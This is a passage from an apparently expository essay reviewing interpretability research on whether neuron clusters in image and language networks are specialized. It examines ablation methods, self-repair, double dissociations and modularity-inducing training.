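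Another way to test this is to compare written descriptions of individual neurons. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) generates a description for each neuron and groups neurons whose descriptions have similar meanings. The larger groups tended to have more interpretable descriptions. One could instead start with the subclusters and measure whether their neurons' descriptions are more alike than those of random groups. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model to refine such descriptions over several rounds.

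A plausible description of a neuron can be wrong, so Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, check each description by measuring how often the concept it names activates the neuron. For one ResNet-18 neuron, the images that activated it most suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The first had an activation rate of 0.26, and the second 0.98. A cluster's description could be checked the same way, except that the named concept would have to activate most of the cluster's neurons.

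## When does a lesion mislead?

Lesion tests measure accuracy on real test images, so they avoid the problems of optimized images and written descriptions. But the way the researcher disables the neurons can cause some of the drop in accuracy, and accuracy may not drop at all even if the network was using those neurons. Even a large drop caused by losing the neurons themselves shows only that the network needs them for something.

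### Zeroing, averaging and swapping

Hod and colleagues disabled neurons by setting weights to zero. A researcher can instead replace a neuron's output with its average over many inputs, as Watanabe's team did, or with the value it had on a different input. People who study language models call these three methods zero, mean and resample ablation.

Zeroing can push a network into states it never meets in normal use. Suppose neuron a outputs between 9 and 11 on every image, with an average of 10, and neuron b outputs between 0 and 4. A neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(a + b − 9). Take an image on which a outputs 11:

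| What the researcher does to a | Value of a | Next neuron if b = 0 | Next neuron if b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11 | 2 | 6 |
| Sets it to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replaces it with its average | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Swaps in its value from another image | 9 | 0 | 4 |

Zeroing a silences the next neuron on every image, so the network also loses what b detected, although the lesion never touched b. The other two methods shift the next neuron's output slightly but preserve the difference that b makes. So a looks crucial under zeroing but nearly irrelevant under the other methods. The constant −9 suits a network in which a is always near 10, and the network was never trained to handle a value of 0. Zeroing removes a component's average output as well as its response to the input, and the extra damage makes the component look more important than it is. For this reason, *The Communication Map of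 a Transformer* (2026), which lesions groups of components in language models, uses averages instead of zeros.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three methods on one scale. They take a pair of inputs from opposite classes, such as a true statement and a false version of it. If a neuron's values on the two inputs have midpoint m, and the second value minus the first is Δ, then replacing the first value with v is a dose of

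λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's output unchanged, 0 sets it to the midpoint of its values on the two inputs, and −1 sets it to its value on the other input. If neuron a outputs 11 on the first input and 9 on the second, zeroing it on the first is a dose of −10, which moves it ten times as far from the midpoint as a swap does. Zeroing it on the second input is a dose of +10, which exaggerates the neuron's normal signal instead of removing it.

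The alternatives have weaknesses too. Replacing a neuron's output with its average can give it a value it never produces, such as 5 for a neuron that outputs 0 on half the images and 10 on the rest. Swapped values are realistic for each neuron, but they can clash with the rest of the network, which is still processing the original image. Swapping also tests something slightly different from ablation. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) includes a theorem that the two can disagree about the same component, and an example in a small trained transformer (the kind of network behind modern language models).

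The random controls in a cluster test are also zeroed, so some of the exaggeration should cancel out. It won't cancel if clustering gathers neurons with large average outputs, because zeroing such a group disturbs the next layer more than zeroing a random one. Some evidence suggests that average output matters. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) ablated groups of units in image networks and found that highly selective units mattered surprisingly little. Selectivity combined with average activity predicted the damage better. This doesn't prove that zeroing causes the effect, because active neurons may contribute more to the network's computation. Repeating the cluster lesions with each neuron's output set to its average instead of zero would test this with almost no extra work.

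Retraining the network without the lesioned neurons measures whether the task requires them, not whether the original network uses them, so the results can differ greatly from those of a lesion. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) studies networks that label sequences and rescale their signals using statistics from the whole sequence. Ablating a component in these networks also cuts a path that other components share, and the ablation and retraining results differ by roughly a factor of ten.

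### Copies and compensation

If two subclusters both detect wheels and either is enough, lesioning only one does not reduce the network's performance. Later layers may also compensate for a lesion, an effect researchers call self-repair.

The best-known example of a misleading lesion comes from GPT-2 small, an early language model. The model reads a sentence that mentions Mary and John and then says that John gave a drink to someone, and it should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads, components that carry information from one word's position to another, copy the name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that ablating all three lowers the model's preference for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads compensate. That small drop would make the three heads look nearly dispensable, but ablating them together with their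 backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

This happens on more than one task. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. Their models had been trained without dropout, so a network can develop this ability even if none of its parts are disabled during training. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the effect of replacing individual attention heads' outputs across a million tokens (words or pieces of words) of ordinary text. For many heads in later layers, the correct token's score fell by less than the head had directly contributed to it, though the repair was incomplete.

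Researchers disagree about how self-repair works. *Copy Suppression* (2023) traced part of it to two heads in GPT-2 small that are active before any damage, unlike a "backup" that lies dormant until the main component fails. These heads lower the score of words the model is already about to predict. When the three main heads are removed, there is less to suppress, so the score recovers somewhat. The two heads account for 39% of the self-repair on the name task.

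Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general works like this. They had four language models judge statements true or false, and changed the dose on the one or two neurons that contributed most to the verdict. They then measured how much each later component contributed:

contribution = own + γλ,

where "own" is a constant and γ is the slope. A dormant backup should contribute nothing new until the loss reaches some level and then switch on. Instead, the contributions followed roughly straight lines. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. In 52 of these it was negative, so they had been working against the main neurons all along, and weakening the main neurons only reduced the opposition. One neuron in the model Gemma 2 went from −2.1 in the intact model to +3.9 at a sufficiently strong dose.

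I would not treat the question as settled.

 

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) splits self-repair into the relief from copy suppression and the increased contributions of all the other components. With ten heads ablated in GPT-2 XL, the other components supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 units of repair, and with twenty or more ablated, they supplied at least twice as much as the relief did. Some of those components may be counterweights of the kind Ahmad and colleagues describe, but the total doesn't show how many. The paper also found self-repair after rounding the heads' weights to 4 bits, which leaves the heads active, so self-repair isn't just a side effect of zeroing.

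Under either account, lesioning a cluster measures what it contributed minus whatever the rest of the network compensated for. It is unclear how much this matters for image classifiers, because most of the evidence comes from transformers, where every later layer has access to the output of every earlier one. In a plain stack such as VGG-16, each layer receives only the output of the layer before it, which may make compensation harder.

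Lesioning a whole group helps when components that can do the same job are in that group, but backups in other groups can still hide the lesion's effect. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* used weights alone to find a group of heads that included five known for continuing repeated text. In six models, it separately ablated the five, the rest of the group, and the whole group. The damage from ablating the whole group didn't equal the sum of the damage from ablating the two parts, which suggests that the group contained both the main heads and their backups.

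The word "redundancy" can mislead, because researchers use it for opposite results. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026), ablating certain components of transformers trained to sort lowered accuracy by 3.1% per component, but ablating them all together lowered it by 43.8%. Some of that difference comes from removing more components. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) found that removing related features together did less than their separate effects would suggest, with a ratio of 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triples. The joint damage exceeds the sum of the separate losses when either of two parts is enough, and falls short of it when the network needs both parts for the same images, like the detectors for a boot's sole and shaft.

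### Clusters made of copies

Copies can also make a cluster look better than it is. Neurons that do nearly the same thing have similar weights and activity, so a clustering algorithm will tend to group them. The group is trivially coherent, and lesioning it may do more damage than a random lesion because it removes every copy, whereas a random lesion usually leaves some behind. The group would then pass both tests even though a single neuron could do the same job.

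Hod and colleagues give two replies. First, clustering by activity should pick up copies more readily than clustering by weights, yet the activity-based clusters were not reliably more important or coherent. Second, they retrained the CIFAR-10 networks without dropout, which encourages a network to store the same information in several neurons, and without a penalty on large weights, which encourages each neuron to draw on many others. They report that many of the results became stronger.

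The first reply is partly convincing, but copies have similar weights too, so weight-based clustering should also find them. And in the CIFAR-10 networks, which did have dropout, the activity-based clusters had much higher visualization scores than the weight-based ones, as we would expect from redundancy.

The second reply depends on results that Hod and colleagues print twice. These are the Fisher statistics and effect measures, with standard errors, for the retrained networks:

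| Clustering | First measure | Second measure |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, whole network | 1.27 / 1.033 ± 0.007 | 1.13 / 0.995 ± 0.015 |
| Weights, by layer | 0.94 / 0.994 ± 0.004 | 0.92 / 1.042 ± 0.011 |
| Activity, whole network | 1.48 / 1.032 ± 0.003 | 1.25 / 1.022 ± 0.011 |
| Activity, by layer | 1.76 / 1.049 ± 0.003 | 1.17 / 1.077 ± 0.010 |

The lesion table lists overall accuracy and the class-wise range. The visualization table lists the same numbers as the visualization score and the output entropy, except that one table has 1.042 where the other has 1.0424. The duplication looks like a copying error, and it was already in the first version of the paper.

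The standard errors suggest which table is wrong:

| CIFAR-10 results | Standard errors, first measure | Standard errors, second measure |
|---|---|---|
| Original networks, lesions | 0.030 to 0.066 | 0.021 to 0.042 |
| Original networks, visualization | 0.004 to 0.011 | 0.008 to 0.012 |
| Retrained networks, printed in both tables | 0.003 to 0.007 | 0.010 to 0.015 |

The disputed errors are about the size of the visualization errors and much smaller than the lesion errors. As in the visualization results, the second measure has the larger error in every row. The numbers therefore probably belong to the visualization experiment, which would mean the lesion results for the retrained networks are missing. However, the errors might also be small because networks trained without dropout respond to lesions more uniformly. Checking the original data would settle which explanation is right.

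If the numbers come from lesions, they support the reply, because the effect measure for overall accuracy rises in all four clusterings. If they come from visualization, they are mostly evidence against it. The Fisher statistic for the visualization score would then fall in all four clusterings, and the activity-based clusters would go from scoring about twice as high as random groups to only 7 to 10% higher. Much of their original coherence would therefore have depended on the dropout and the weight penalty, possibly through redundancy. These clusters would still score higher than random groups, so Hod and colleagues' modest claim that redundancy is not the only driver of their results could hold for coherence. The retrained networks would provide no evidence about importance.

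*Clustering Units in Neural Networks* adds to this worry. It found that dropout greatly increased how neatly neurons grouped by function, while other kinds of regularization had smaller effects.

One could test a suspicious cluster by lesioning all but one of its neurons and scaling up the remaining neuron's output to make up for the lesioned ones. If accuracy mostly recovers, the cluster consists largely of copies.

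### Needed for everything

Even if a lesion has none of these problems, accuracy may collapse because the group does something that every task requires. In that case, the collapse is weak evidence that the group is specialized.

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, describe an extreme case in language models, which they call keystone neurons. They gave each model four prompts, on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and multilingual tasks, picked out the neurons that were among the most active on all four, and silenced the top-ranked ones. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, silencing 90 neurons out of about 1.2 million reduced accuracy on all four kinds of task to zero. Silencing 90 random neurons barely changed accuracy, which fell from 71.3% to 70.6% on the general-knowledge test.

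Replacing the neurons' outputs with their averages, or with their values at the first generated word, also reduced accuracy to zero, so zeroing the outputs doesn't explain the result. The general-knowledge test is multiple choice with four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. A model that scores zero has probably stopped giving usable answers, which is different from losing its knowledge. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy also fell to zero on every task, yet the model could still predict ordinary web text fairly well. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, rose only from 15.7 to 19.5. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, perplexity rose from 11.8 to 522, so the damage was much more severe.

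A single neuron of this kind could make a whole subcluster look important. If the subcluster contains one thirty-second of its layer, the chance that none of its 19 random controls includes the crucial neuron is (31/32)¹⁹, about 55%. The subcluster would then rank above every control, whatever its other neurons did. Lesioning its neurons one at a time would reveal this.

### What a double dissociation adds

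A lesion that hurts one task and spares another isn't enough to show that the lesioned neurons are specialized. In Fashion-MNIST, for example, shirts are easy to confuse with coats, while boots resemble few other items. Mild damage anywhere in the network might therefore reduce accuracy on shirts but not on boots, even if no neurons are specialized for shirts.

A double dissociation, in which lesion A harms task 1 more than lesion B does but harms task 2 less, rules out the explanation that both tasks depend on one shared resource. If they did, and more of that resource never made either task worse, then A must have destroyed more of it to harm task 1 more, so A couldn't harm task 2 less. The two tasks must therefore depend on the network in different ways, which is why Saha, Bergen and Khosla require a double dissociation as proof of separate computations.

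Neuropsychologists have long argued about how much a double dissociation proves. *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) examined a network that read words aloud by way of their meanings and had no separate parts for concrete and abstract words. Damage to the connections from spelling to meaning still impaired abstract words more, and severe damage to the connections that cleaned up imprecise meanings impaired concrete words more. Both sets of connections handled every word, but concrete words had richer meanings and so relied more on the clean-up. Lesions of the same size in the same place also had varied effects, which makes it risky to draw conclusions from individual cases.

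With 16 subclusters and 10 classes, there are 120 pairs of lesions and 45 pairs of classes, so a double dissociation could appear in any of 5,400 combinations. Some will appear by chance. A researcher should therefore count how many appear among random groups of neurons of the same sizes.

Dunn and Kirsner (2003), in *What Can We Infer from Double Dissociations?*, question the inference itself. Separate modules can produce double dissociations, but other arrangements can produce them too. The eight-neuron network whose clusters compute 0.8x + 0.6y and 0.6x − 0.8y is a simple example. If x and y are independent, with average 0 and variance 1, the average squared errors after each lesion are:

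| Disabled cluster | Error in reporting x | Error in reporting y |
|---|---|---|
| a neurons | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| b neurons | 0.36 | 0.64 |

Disabling a harms x more, and disabling b harms y more, yet both clusters serve both tasks. Whether a stricter definition of double dissociation, in which the second task must be completely unharmed, would exclude this case depends on the measure. If a report counts as correct whenever its average squared error is below 0.5, disabling a makes only the report of x count as wrong, and disabling b only the report of y. Classification accuracy also misses some damage, because it records only which class gets the highest score, and small changes in the scores may not change which class that is.

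Double dissociation is still useful for rejecting false claims of specialization. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes "phantom specialization", in which searches on different kinds of input find different but interchangeable circuits. If either circuit can handle both kinds of input, lesioning just one should leave performance on both intact, so the test would show no specialization.

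### A microprocessor with known parts

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording lesioned a system that engineers already understand. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and game consoles, running three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall). They disabled its transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the remaining transistors, which made up roughly a tenth of the chip, were necessary for only one game.

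The chip's transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, so disabling one can stop a single game if only that game relies on the affected operation. If one transistor is necessary only for Donkey Kong and another only for Space Invaders, they form a double dissociation, which would usually be taken as evidence of specialization even though neither transistor is specialized for a game.

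Lesioning a group of transistors that matched the chip's arithmetic unit would be more informative than lesioning one transistor inside it, but it wouldn't make the games better tests. Starting Donkey Kong isn't a sub-task of the chip, and recognizing trucks may not be a sub-task of an image network. If lesioning a cluster hurts only the recognition of trucks, the cluster might detect trucks, or it might detect wheels in a data set where little else has them. One could distinguish these by lesioning the cluster and testing the network on trucks with their wheels hidden, where a wheel detector should matter much less.

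### Lesioning in combination

Several of these problems arise from disabling one group at a time, so an obvious remedy is to disable groups in many combinations, as Fakhar and Hilgetag did to calculate Shapley values for their Space Invaders network. For two groups, A and B, where ℓ is the accuracy lost, A's Shapley value is

½[ℓ(A) + ℓ(A ∪ B) − ℓ(B)].

One can also calculate the interaction, ℓ(A ∪ B) − ℓ(A) − ℓ(B), which is the damage beyond the sum of the separate losses. Three invented cases show why both are useful:

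| Relation between A and B | A alone | B alone | Both | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Either one is enough | 0 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Same images need both | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 | −20 |

Single lesions would not detect the copies in the second case. The Shapley value corrects this, but it is the same in all three cases, so only the interaction shows how the groups are related.

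Calculating every interaction quickly becomes impractical, so Gong and colleagues propose a method for finding backups that needs less computation. They ablate a chosen set of components, then measure how much this increases the effect of ablating each remaining one. A backup should matter little at first and much more once the main components are gone. The 2020 double lesions measured nearly the same thing for pairs of subclusters. In GPT-2 small, the method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model and 50% for guessing. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the result depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is damaged.

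Gong and colleagues also prove that no score based only on a component's activity, gradient and single-lesion effect in the intact network can always distinguish a fully dormant backup from a useless component. Better statistics for single lesions can't solve this problem, because the data don't contain the necessary information.

One could calculate each cluster's Shapley value separately for each class and compare the results with those for random groups. This would account for copies and compensation while still showing which classes depend on which groups. The choice of ablation method would matter more, however, because many of the combinations remove half the network or more. With zeroing, much of the average would come from states the network never enters in normal use. Replacing outputs with averages and limiting the combinations to two or three groups would keep the network closer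 to normal operation.

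## Does making a network more clustered make its clusters specialize?

Most of the lesion and visualization tests described so far used ordinarily trained networks, whose clusters are only weakly separated. This might be why lesions rarely reduce performance on particular classes more than random damage does. If so, separating the clusters more sharply should make them more specialized. Researchers have tried this mainly by building networks from two sparsely linked halves or by penalizing connections between clusters during training.

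### Two modules with a narrow link

Gabriel Béna and Dan Goodman took the first approach in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, posted in 2021 and published in *Nature Communications* in January 2025. Their basic network has two modules of 25 neurons. Within a module, every neuron connects to every other, and the network runs for a few time steps so signals can pass back and forth. Each module receives one of two handwritten digits. The network must output one of the digits if both are even or both are odd, and the other digit otherwise.

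This task divides almost perfectly between the modules, because each can recognize its own digit and the only information that must pass between them is whether each digit is even or odd.

Béna and Goodman controlled the fraction p of the 625 possible connections in each direction that actually exist. They measured structure with modularity, Q, which is the share of connections that lie inside modules minus the share expected by chance. For two equal modules this is

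Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p)/2(1 + p).

| Connections each way | p | Share of connections inside modules | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 625 | 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 86% | 0.36 |
| 69 | 0.11 | 90% | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.016 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.0016 | 99.8% | 0.498 |

They then measured how closely each module was tied to each digit, in three ways:

- **Probing.** They froze the network and trained a second one to read a digit from a single module's activity.
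- **Ablation.** They trained a readout to identify the digits from both modules, blanked out one module, and measured how much worse the readout became at each digit.
- **Correlation.** They kept one digit the same, changed the other, and checked how similar the module's activity remained.

Each method gives a score for the link between a module and a digit, rescaled so that 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one. A module's specialization is its score for one digit minus its score for the other. Suppose a probe reads a module's own digit correctly 91% of the time and the other digit 55% of the time. Guessing would be correct 10% of the time, so the rescaled scores are 0.9 and 0.5, and the module's specialization is 0.4. If the other module has the same scores with the digits swapped, the network's specialization is also 0.4.

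On all three measures, specialization was weak even when Q was above 0.4, and it rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum of 0.5. At Q = 0.4, nine in ten connections already stay inside a module. In the pruned MNIST networks of 2020, only about half of the connection strength stayed inside a cluster, though those networks were divided into four clusters rather than two. If a similar relationship holds for image classifiers, ordinary training leaves their clusters far less separated than they would need to be for strong specialization.

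The rise looks sharp partly because of the scale, though, since the whole range from ten connections to one falls within the last 0.02 of Q. The task needs only one yes-or-no answer to cross the link, and 69 connections can carry far more than that, so it isn't surprising that much more crosses. The result is better understood as a claim about how much information the link can carry than as a threshold in Q that other networks should share.

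A low score here means that information about the other digit has reached the module. Each module receives only its own digit as input, so it still has to do at least the first part of recognizing that digit. The wiring therefore still correctly shows which neurons first process the left-hand digit.

Béna and Goodman also found that specialization was weaker when both modules saw both digits. It then depended mainly on module size, appearing once a module was too small to recognize both digits by itself. A narrow layer of five neurons before the output increased specialization. Specialization decreased when each module had its own output and the network used the more confident one, because one module often came to determine the answer and so needed information about both digits. The researchers point out that having one module determine the answer while the other supplies context is also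 a kind of specialization, which their measures don't detect.

Specialization changed while a network was processing a single pair of digits. In densely linked networks, it dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate. When only one digit had appeared, the module still receiving noise also began to carry information about that digit. A single lesion score for such a network would average over these changes.

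### Penalizing connections between clusters

Golechha and colleagues tried to separate clusters in more familiar networks. Their 2025 paper first appeared as *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, a promise that the current title no longer makes. They divided a layer's neurons in advance into four equal blocks, without regard to what the neurons did, and rewarded the network for keeping its weights inside the blocks. The reward is

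C = (sum of squared weights inside blocks)/(sum of all squared weights),

and training minimizes the usual error minus λC, where λ sets the strength of the reward. Squaring makes large weights count for more. If one weight of 3 stays inside a block and one weight of 1 crosses, C is 9/10, although a quarter of the total absolute weight crosses.

They also checked how clustered networks are without this reward. They ran spectral clustering on a layer's weights and, separately, on its gradients, the adjustments that training makes to each weight. The idea behind using gradients is that weights which training adjusts together may belong to the same computation. On CIFAR-10, the gradient-based clusters were slightly cleaner, but with two clusters C was still only about 0.6, against 0.5 by chance. For Pythia-70m, a small language model, they report these values of C:

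| Number of clusters | Chance | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.601 | 0.983 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.966 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.946 |

Golechha and colleagues conclude that clusters in ordinarily trained networks are highly enmeshed. The exact figures are hard to interpret because they could overstate or understate how clustered the networks are. Chance is 1/k only if the clusters are equal in size. Two clusters that split both the input and the output neurons 72 to 28 would score 0.60 even if every weight were the same, so the value of 0.6 may reflect no structure. The printed algorithm also groups input and output neurons separately, with no step for matching the two sets of groups. If the code has no such step either, C could be near chance simply because the input groups are numbered differently from the corresponding output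 groups.

The networks trained with the reward, by contrast, clearly did separate into blocks. To find out whether these blocks had separate functions, the researchers used two kinds of lesion. They switched off a single block to test whether it was necessary, and switched off all but one to test whether the remaining block was sufficient.

In a clustered CIFAR-10 network, one block was nearly sufficient for recognizing ships, and another was both necessary and sufficient for trucks. The ship block also helped with airplanes and birds. Networks trained without the reward for clustering also showed this apparent specialization, so Golechha and colleagues found no extra specialization from clustering.

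The comparison casts doubt on the test as well as on the clusters. The blocks in an ordinary network are arbitrary sets of neurons, so they serve as random controls, yet they also produced class-specific results. A simple explanation is that a badly damaged network may classify every picture as a ship, which would make the remaining block look sufficient for recognizing ships. Counting how often the damaged network misclassifies other pictures as ships would show whether this happened.

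The results for language models are weaker still. Gemma, fine-tuned on chemistry questions, hardly specialized by question type with or without the reward, and it performed worse with it. For GPT-2, the main text and an appendix interpret the same graph in opposite ways. According to the main text, at most one or two blocks in the clustered model can solve a typical example alone, but the appendix says three often can. The graph can't support either conclusion until someone resolves this contradiction.

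Clustering did make the circuit for each class smaller. The researchers removed every connection that a CIFAR-10 network didn't need for a given class and counted the remaining parameters. On average, the ordinary network needed 61% more parameters per class than the clustered one. Smaller circuits are easier to study, even if the blocks that contain them have no recognizable function.

### A larger test with a different answer

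Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, repeated the comparison on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. They divided layers of 512 neurons into four modules and compared ordinary training, the reward for clustering, and their own method, competitive routing. With routing, only the module that responds most strongly to an image stays on. Training encourages one module to respond clearly more strongly than the others to each image, and encourages the modules to be selected about equally often across images. Routing places no constraint on the weights.

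They first measured how much knowing which module is most active helps predict the image's class (the mutual information between the two). With four modules, this can be at most 1.39 nats.

| Training | Accuracy | Information about class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.036 |
| Reward for clustering | 57.7% | 0.049 |
| Competitive routing | 57.8% | 0.649 |

Clustering the weights had almost no effect on this measure, which agrees with the 2025 results. Routing made the modules far more class-specific at the same accuracy and tended to send related classes to the same module.

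Rossigneux and Haroun then ran lesions. They assigned each class to the module that responded most strongly to it most often, disabled the modules one at a time, and compared the loss of accuracy on a module's own classes with the loss on all the others (in percentage points):

| Training | Layer | Own classes | Other classes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | second | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
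| Reward for clustering | second | 37.4 | 15.5 | 21.9 |
| Competitive routing | second | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Ordinary | third | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 |
| Reward for clustering | third | 24.5 | 10.6 | 13.9 |
| Competitive routing | third | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.2 |

The reward for clustering roughly doubled the gap in both layers. The smallest gap among the eight modules trained with the reward was 14.1 points, larger than the largest gap among the eight ordinary modules, 13.7 points. By this lesion test, clusters that were more separate were also more specialized by class.

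The researchers instead stress the drawback that classes were divided unevenly among the modules. In the third layer of the clustered network, one module owned 86 of the 100 classes, and the others owned two, four and eight. This imbalance could inflate the gaps. A module that owns only two classes owns the two that excite it exceptionally strongly, so removing it is likely to hurt those classes most. For the module with 86 classes, the comparison group is only the 14 classes it doesn't own. The comparison would be fairer if every module were assigned the 25 classes that excite it most relative to the other modules. The lesion results also come from a single training run per method.

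The low information score doesn't invalidate the lesion result, because a network can depend on one module to recognize trucks even if another module responds more strongly to nearly every picture. The lesion table is the best evidence so far that separating clusters changes what they do, and the experiment is worth repeating with several runs and balanced classes.

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* had already described two simple ways to make networks more clustered. Filan and colleagues penalized a quantity derived from the graph Laplacian, which lowered the average n-cut of small pruned networks from 7.11 to 5.51 but reduced test accuracy by about four points. They also started training from weights that already favoured ten arbitrary groups. For pruned MNIST networks, this lowered the n-cut from 8.88 to 5.75 with no loss of accuracy. They measured only the wiring of these networks,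 not what the clusters did. Lesioning the networks trained from those starting weights would be an easy way to test whether stronger clusters bring specialization, since this method has no ongoing penalty that could distort training.

### Do separate kinds of input create separate clusters?

The reverse question is whether a network's wiring becomes more clustered when it has two clearly different jobs. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* began with the hypothesis that clusters arise because different regions of a network process different types of input, and tested it by mixing datasets. It used MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and LINES, an artificial set of images labeled by the number of white vertical lines they contain.

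In the "overlapping" mixtures, every class contained examples from both sources. In the "separate" mixtures, classes 0 to 4 came from one source and classes 5 to 9 from the other. If the hypothesis was right, a network trained on a mixture should have a lower n-cut than networks trained on either source alone. These are the averages over ten networks:

| Training data | N-cut without dropout | N-cut with dropout |
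|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.00 | 1.84 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.06 | 1.84 |
| LINES | 1.60 | 1.14 |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10, overlapping | 1.82 | 1.78 |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10, separate | 1.59 | 1.52 |
| LINES and MNIST, overlapping | 1.76 | 1.27 |
| LINES and MNIST, separate | 1.84 | 1.52 |
| LINES and CIFAR-10, overlapping | 1.63 | 1.42 |
| LINES and CIFAR-10, separate | 1.54 | 1.38 |

The prediction held in five of the 12 comparisons: all four that mixed MNIST with CIFAR-10, and one that mixed LINES with CIFAR-10. In the other seven, the mixture fell between its two sources. The researchers called the results ambiguous and drew no conclusion, though they noted that LINES is very artificial and that the mixture of MNIST and CIFAR-10 might be more representative.

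Filan and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with 12 clusters instead of four and reported that the prediction failed. But they tested only mixtures of LINES and MNIST, for which the prediction had already failed in 2020. They left out the combination of digits and photographs, for which it had held every time. The rerun therefore adds little evidence against the hypothesis.

The prediction is unusually hard to satisfy for mixtures that include LINES. Networks trained on LINES alone are already very clustered, so a network trained on a mixture has to reach an even lower n-cut while also learning a second task that produces less clustering. Comparing each network with shuffled copies of itself would have been fairer.

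More importantly, neither paper lesioned the mixed networks. The source of every image is known, so one could disable each cluster and compare the damage to performance on digits and on photographs. That would show whether the low n-cut of 1.59 comes from a digit region and a photograph region. It would also avoid a problem with class-wise lesions, because digits and photographs probably share fewer features than cats and dogs do.

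Other experiments in the 2021 paper modestly support the idea. Small convolutional networks that had to add two images, presented in different input channels, were somewhat more clustered than networks that saw two images of the same class. Of 30 networks that had to compute 512 polynomials built from the same nine terms, 28 were more clustered than all of their shuffled copies. A clustered solution would make sense for both tasks, but again nobody tested whether the clusters matched the sub-tasks.

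### Communities in language models

In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) also looked for communities of components in three related language models, Llama, Llama-Chat and Vicuna. They labelled test datasets with the cognitive skills that the questions require, such as memory or social cognition, and used pruning to estimate how much each part of a model (a "module") matters for each dataset. They then linked modules that support similar skills and used a network-analysis algorithm to group them into communities.

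In all three models, however strongly they were pruned, the communities had significantly different mixes of skills. This is weaker evidence of specialization than it sounds, because the modules were linked by shared skills in the first place. In a less circular comparison, the researchers grouped the skills by the modules they rely on, and the groups did not match the standard categories of cognitive function, such as memory or language.

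To test the communities, Bhandari and colleagues fine-tuned the models on data for particular skills. They adjusted either the community matched to the skill, a random set of the same number of modules, or all the modules, and compared the results with an untouched model. Fine-tuning the matching community changed its weights the most, but did not clearly improve accuracy over fine-tuning random modules. Fine-tuning all the modules worked best.

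The random sets make this a well-controlled experiment, but fine-tuning shows where a model *can* learn a skill, while a lesion shows where it currently performs one. A large model may be able to improve at arithmetic by adjusting almost any of its parts, even if only some of them do arithmetic now. A more direct test would be to disable each community and compare the damage across skills, using questions that were not used to form the communities.

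### Why might clusters lack functions of their own?

The best-tested explanation is that modules may not specialize when they are large and the links between them are broad, because nothing forces them to divide the work. In the two-digit networks, reducing the number of neurons or the number of links increased specialization, depending on the design. But the experiments used tiny networks and one kind of task, and nobody has varied these numbers in the same way for ordinary image classifiers.

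Modules can fail to specialize when their sub-tasks need the same information. When Béna and Goodman made the two digits match very often, specialization disappeared, since knowing one digit was usually enough to know the other. Specialization was stronger when the modules processed letters drawn from two separate sets. Overlap between sub-tasks might also explain why the clusters of an ImageNet network serve most classes alike, but that is still a conjecture.

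The two-digit networks and the lesion gaps on ImageNet-100 support weak clustering as an explanation. The Pythia result counts against it, because C rose above 0.96 with four clusters and the blocks were still no better at solving examples alone than arbitrary blocks in an ordinary model. But the reward applied only to certain weight matrices, and later layers of a transformer have access to every earlier layer's output, so blocks that are separate within one matrix can mix immediately afterwards. A network can therefore score very high on C and still have broad connections between its clusters.

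Training might cluster a network's weights without creating meaningful sub-tasks. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* tests this by training networks on images of random pixels with random labels. With 60,000 images, the networks learned nothing and were no more clustered than their shuffled copies, so the training procedure alone doesn't produce clustering. With 3,000 images, the ten networks trained without dropout memorized every label, and all were more clustered than every shuffled copy. Their average n-cut was 1.88, the same as for networks trained without dropout on pictures of clothing.

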